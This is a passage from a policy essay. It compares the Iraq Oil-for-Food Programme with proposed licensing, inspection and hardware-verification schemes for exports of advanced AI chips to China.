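A case in Singapore involved more money but is less clear. In February 2025 prosecutors there charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they bought. The government valued the servers at about $390 million and believed they might contain Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and ministers did not know whether they had stayed there.

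The House committee also claims that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries for some of its sales. The presence of a suspicious intermediary in an application is not evidence that it smuggled anything, but the claim does suggest that licence applications can bring doubtful companies to the government's attention if officials have time to look.

### What would an agreement permit?

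No agreement of this kind is in force. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the new American rule took effect. After returning from the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the proper American restrictions on chips were already in place.

The most detailed proposal is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. They want to stop the development of such systems, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using present-day AI. This goal is much stricter than that of American licensing, which aims to keep China behind.

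The draft limits training by the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition of member states would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would prohibit training another model with that much computation.

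The chip rules are meant to make these limits enforceable. Member states would use company reports, intelligence, electricity records and whistleblowers to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would do about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. At the same speed, 758 H100s, the number at which the American data-centre rule begins to apply, would reach the upper threshold in about a month.

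Members could still buy and sell chips, but large numbers could go only to facilities that inspectors can enter. The draft also includes export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and sanctions against governments that refuse to take part.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier survey from the same institute, examines how countries could check each other's compliance. It describes a registry in which each data centre would record what its chips had done. Inspectors would check the entries, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a secret training run. The survey deliberately leaves out enforcement and does not design an authority.

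The three arrangements divide responsibility as follows:

| | American licensing | Survey of 2024 | Draft agreement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | BIS, with other US departments | Left open | Coalition authorities, for training between the two thresholds |
| Who inspects? | Private laboratories before export, then mainly the buyer | International inspectors | Coalition inspectors, alongside separate American and Chinese checks |
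| Who decides a dispute? | The head of BIS hears appeals | Left open | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs the agreement |

The last row shows the draft's main weakness. A council with two members has no majority if they disagree, and the dispute most likely to destroy the agreement would be between those two. The drafters chose a two-member council because they think an agreement has to reflect who holds power in AI and that a small council can adapt faster. To address mistrust, they support each country's own intelligence gathering as well as the common inspections, so neither would have to rely on the other's assurances.

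They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, and that everyone would lose some useful technology. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist.

### Can a chip report its own location?

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but China and the United States would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings.

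Remote location checks would be less intrusive. A server at a known position would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. A dishonest owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

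The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. If a smuggler extracts the key, another device can answer the checks from the approved place while the chip works elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore thought chips probably needed better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method. The checks would also need newly made chips or a second processor fitted beside existing ones.

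Other devices could limit what a chip does. One would slow the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for the groups to train a large model together. This would need physical monitoring but only small changes to existing technology. Another would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to record its work or control which other chips it can communicate with. A tamper-proof case might destroy the chip if someone opened it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

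That estimate dates from November 2024 and assumed someone would pay for the work. They judged that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, and that governments should start early on the ones that take longest.

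## Which lessons from Iraq apply to permitted AI chip exports, and which do not?

The lessons from Iraq that apply best to chip exports are about how officials check sales: a published list with deadlines, scrutiny of middlemen, a second count of what arrives, and records kept by outsiders. Iraq is a poor guide to enforcement because the Security Council could impose its terms on a defeated country, whereas the United States and China would have to agree to mutual inspections.

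*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, calls nuclear safeguards the most frequently cited model for an AI agreement. Under these safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The parallels with Iraq below are therefore inferences from the Programme's record, except where a named analyst draws them.

### Who is the buyer?

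Suppose the United States and China have signed an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, under which large numbers of chips may go only to data centres that inspectors can enter. A Chinese cloud company applies to buy 10,000 H200s from Nvidia through a distributor. The order would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price of the similar H100. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about that many H200s by November 2026, according to a Reuters report that the Financial Express repeated.

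Iraq could choose its own intermediaries. SOMO sold oil to companies with little more than a fax machine, which made the surcharges easy to hide, and the 661 Committee never agreed to screen the buyers. American chip licensing has a similar weakness. BIS approved sales involving New Matrix, a company with an address in an industrial park near Beijing. *New York Times* reporters found the building empty, and the park's property managers had no record of the company, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. New Matrix's owners have ties to a private equity firm under American trade restrictions. The empty building does not prove smuggling, but a visit before approval would have raised the possibility.

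Under the agreement, the distributor would have to register, disclose its owners, receive a visit and ask permission before reselling. A ban on all intermediaries might have worked for Iraqi oil, because refineries could buy directly, but it would be less practical for chips, which often reach a data centre inside servers that another company has assembled.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares identity checks on buyers of compute with banks' checks on their customers. Ansari warns that a developer could split a training run among several suppliers, as money launderers split deposits to stay below reporting limits. The paper cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations, the level below which the draft agreement leaves training unrestricted. Registration therefore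 works only if one office can add up all of a customer's orders and rentals, much as the Council tried to add up Iraq's orders of antibiotics in 2002.

### How long may the review take?

The Goods Review List replaced most of the open-ended holds on Iraqi contracts with published thresholds and deadlines. The same approach would suit the chip order, because reviewers can compare a chip's performance with a threshold more easily than they can judge a truck's potential for military use.

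They could also approve part of an order. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it had sought, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

Under the Goods Review List, silence from the reviewers counted as approval. That rule should not apply to an order as large as 10,000 H200s. Running at half their peak speed, these chips would reach the draft agreement's upper limit for training, 10²⁴ operations, in a little over two days. If the reviewers miss their deadline, the application should go to senior officials with a short deadline of their own.

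The list would also need regular revision. A ten-year-old corrosion-resistant pump is as useful to a chemical weapons plant as a new one. But Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A fixed threshold would soon catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

Deadlines carry the opposite risk of hasty reviews. BIS may already have rushed some, judging by The Information's report of pressure on its staff. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by Outlook India, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. Neither claim is proven, but the Programme's no-objection procedure shows that a sale can meet its deadline without anyone having read the contract.

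Workload would be a weaker excuse for BIS than it was for the UN. OIP received nearly 4,000 contracts in a single phase, while BIS's chip approvals up to May 2026 covered only 21 applications. Even if BIS received several times as many, a small staff could study each one.

### What would the reviewers miss?

American and British officials checked Iraqi contracts for signs of weapons but let through contracts that included kickbacks. Chip reviewers could make a similar mistake if they focus on performance, because they can't learn who owns a distributor from laboratory tests.

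An engineer, a financial investigator and a data-centre operations specialist should therefore each have to approve the sale and record a finding, even if they find nothing wrong. The finding should state any suspicion plainly, unlike OIP's vague remarks about prices.

Requiring more signatures can also encourage box-ticking, so a second team should re-examine a random sample of approved sales from the start, instead of waiting years for an audit as the UN did with Saybolt.

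### Payment and delivery

Payment could depend on delivery, as it did for Iraq's suppliers. The Chinese company would put its $310 million in escrow until inspectors had matched 10,000 serial numbers in the declared data centre. Nvidia and its distributor would then have a strong reason to make sure no chips went missing on the way.

This would do little to prevent diversion after Nvidia has been paid, because the buyer may be the one who wants to move the chips. A deposit would extend the incentive if the buyer got it back in yearly instalments while inspectors kept finding the chips, but it would have to be large. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s was selling in China for about $900,000, according to a Reuters report cited in Sen's article, *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. That is about $112,500 per chip, although some of it pays for the rest of the server. A deposit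 of 10 per cent of the purchase price, or $3,100 a chip, would not deter someone who could resell at such prices.

The bank holding the account should not also finance the buyer or the distributor. BNP had both roles in the Oil-for-Food program, which gave it a reason to hide its clients' names from the UN. No bank could detect a side payment that never passed through the account, so the financial investigator would have to find those.

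The inspectors would check chips at delivery, as Cotecna checked goods at Iraq's border. A single count is not enough, however, as the smuggling on the *Essex* showed. For chips, a second count would take little extra effort. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a register that would track each advanced chip from factory to destruction. At a minimum, it would need reports from Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If Nvidia reported sending 10,000 chips and inspectors found 9,600, the gap would be obvious within days.

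The inspectors might have to work outside China. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of the chips the United States had licensed for each Chinese buyer had to stay outside the mainland. Inspectors posted only at Chinese ports would miss those chips.

### Chips that nobody declared

The UN's border inspectors could check only Programme cargoes, and nuclear inspectors in Iraq had faced a similar problem. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq was then working secretly on a bomb while the agency inspected the material Iraq had declared.

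The IAEA drew up a protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it. In states that sign, the agency still has very limited means of confirming a suspicion about a secret site, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). It can ask for a special inspection but rarely does. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, but no government used this power in the convention's first 25 years.

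These powers probably go unused because asking for such an inspection amounts to an accusation. Under a chip agreement, inspectors could choose some undeclared sites at random every year, so a visit would not suggest suspicion of the host. They would still need to know roughly how many chips were missing. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because a developer can link many small sites over a network.

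### Watching how the buyer uses the chips

Chips in a rack are as easy to find as the generators that UN observers visited in Iraq, but the chips' owner can change what they are used for in minutes. The company's 10,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run in a few days, so monthly visits would provide little evidence that no such run had taken place.

Ansari rates how close various checks are to being usable. The Iraqi counterparts in this table are inferences:

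| Check on the shipment | Nearest Iraqi counterpart | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit and count the chips | Cotecna's count at the border | Usable now |
| Power meters reveal large clusters | Gauging a tanker after loading | Usable now, for rough detection |
| Register of every chip and its owner | Approval papers for each contract | Near-term |
| Timed signals that locate a chip | Observers' repeat visits to a truck | Near-term, in software |
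| Meter inside the chip that counts its calculations | Flow meters at Ceyhan | Needs research |

The meter inside the chip would do the most to prevent secret training, but it is the furthest from being ready. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its calculations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years to deploy it widely. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centre, as Scher and colleagues propose for the early years of their agreement.

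### When someone reports a violation

A former employee might write to the inspectors three months later, claiming that an unregistered customer is using 2,000 of the chips. When the captain of the *Essex* sent the UN a similar warning, OIP let Saybolt investigate its own inspector. An agreement should instead name an office that must open a case, gather evidence and report to every member by a set date. Neither Nvidia nor the officials who approved the sale should run the investigation.

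American enforcement may already have this problem. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore compute supplier, stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents in charge. The evidence is thin, but Business Today also mentions lawmakers pressing the head of BIS over whether Nvidia intervened in a smuggling investigation.

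The office would also need access to the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a rule under which refusing access could itself count as a breach of procedure. The Volcker inquiry had no such rule and depended on the ledgers of a fallen government. Negotiators dealing with Washington or Beijing cannot count on getting records that way.

Data centres should deposit copies of their activity logs with inspectors from the first day. Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry made the same objection in the 1990s, when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. To protect trade secrets, companies could seal their logs, and inspectors could open them only after an allegation. A dishonest company could still falsify a log before sealing it, so inspectors would have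 to compare samples with the site's electricity use.

The licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published leave out how many chips arrived, which shows why logs of delivery and use matter as well as approvals.

### Great powers instead of a defeated state

Iraq accepted the Programme under an embargo that it could not end, and the governments supervising the Programme were not subject to its rules. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would write the rules, judge disputes and also be inspected. Either could block a finding against itself, as Syria could on the 661 Committee.

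Nuclear and chemical inspectors have the same difficulty. Neither inspectorate can impose serious penalties itself, so both depend on the Security Council and individual governments (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). In 2021 the chemical weapons inspectorate found that Syria had violated the convention and suspended some of its rights, but Russia's support for Syria prevented the Council from going further. Powerful states can also leave agreements, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

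An automatic suspension with an end date might help. If inspectors reported missing chips, deliveries to the buyer would stop for 60 days without a vote. The buyer's government could not block the suspension, and the accusing government could not prolong it indefinitely, as Washington did with its holds on Iraqi contracts. After the 60 days, a government that still had doubts could stop exporting or withdraw from the agreement. An agreement between great powers cannot remove that option, so the agreement lasts only while both sides gain from it.

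*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues about when rivals accept such limits. They think the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it would have preserved the American lead. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

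Iraq came to doubt that compliance would end the sanctions, which suggests that a government needs a reliable reward for complying. In Belfield's proposal, the reward is access to advanced chips, but he expected China to stay out. The reward may also be weak, since Beijing itself limits imports of the H200.

### A few suppliers instead of thousands

Thousands of companies sold goods to Iraq through the Programme, too many for OIP to know well. Belfield writes that many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three firms, whereas each nuclear dual-use item has 6 to 59 manufacturers. According to Ansari, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors in 2023. An inspectorate could therefore count chips at a few factories before they reached any middleman, which was never possible with pumps or wheat.

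Concentration also gives the supplier power. The UN could have excluded almost any company from the Programme and found another, but excluding Nvidia would end most of the trade, so regulators may hesitate to punish the company.

The advantage may not last. Control through chip manufacturing weakens by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. Secure meters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so they might arrive just as China becomes able to make enough chips without them. James described Chinese-made chips as already dominating the domestic market in August 2026. The scenarios are rough, but they support starting with inspections and a register, which need less research.

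### Using a chip without moving it

Border inspections, the centre of the UN's system in Iraq, are less useful for chips because chips can be used remotely. Iraq had to import a pump before it could use the pump to clean Baghdad's water, but a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia. Inspectors would therefore need to check who rents compute as well as who buys processors.

Limits on renting must be set as amounts of compute rather than shares of revenue. According to Sen, Nvidia reportedly asked its data-centre partners in November 2026 to earn at least 51 per cent of their cloud revenue from customers outside China. If revenue roughly matches use, a data centre with 10,000 H200s could still devote 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the capacity at which the new American rule requires a licence.

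A developer can also train one model in several countries at once. Ansari reports that companies have done this across continents for models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Leading models are much larger, and it is unclear whether the method would work at that size. If it does, inspectors would learn little from even a perfect count in each building unless they could compare the buildings.

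### What delay costs

If the 10,000 chips have a useful life of five years, each month of delay wastes about $5 million of their $310 million price. A four-week review would be tolerable, but a two-year hold, like the one Gordon described on medical equipment for Iraq, would use up 40 per cent of the chips' value.

Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly overtake them. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's latest line, yet the price of H200 servers in China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026. A chip can become more expensive even as it becomes less competitive if buyers cannot get anything better. Delay therefore harms the buyer mainly through lost time and a weaker position against rivals, whatever happens to the resale price.

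Reviewers of chip exports to China have a stronger motive to delay than reviewers of Iraq's contracts had. Slowing a Chinese competitor is a purpose of American policy, whereas few officials would have admitted wanting Iraq's sewage plants to stay broken. Delay did more human harm in Iraq, so the case for a deadline on chip reviews rests mostly on trust. China would have little reason to admit inspectors if the sales that inspections were meant to permit never went through.

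### Doubts about the comparison

Some analysts doubt that inspections can control AI. Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear weapons need rare materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software with uses throughout society. Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) also rejects the nuclear model. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the best precedents for binding controls on compute.

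As doubters point out, chips emit no radiation for a border guard to detect. Neither did most of the goods Iraq imported, so on this point the Programme is a closer precedent than nuclear safeguards. It is also discouraging, because the vehicles Iraq diverted left no trace either.

Hatz defends such comparisons on different grounds, arguing that a precedent can supply warnings and useful concepts even when the technologies differ, and that learning that a method will not transfer is also a result. The Iraqi controls offer no guidance on a problem Ansari raises. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its parameters can copy them, and counting chips in the data centre will not recover the copies.
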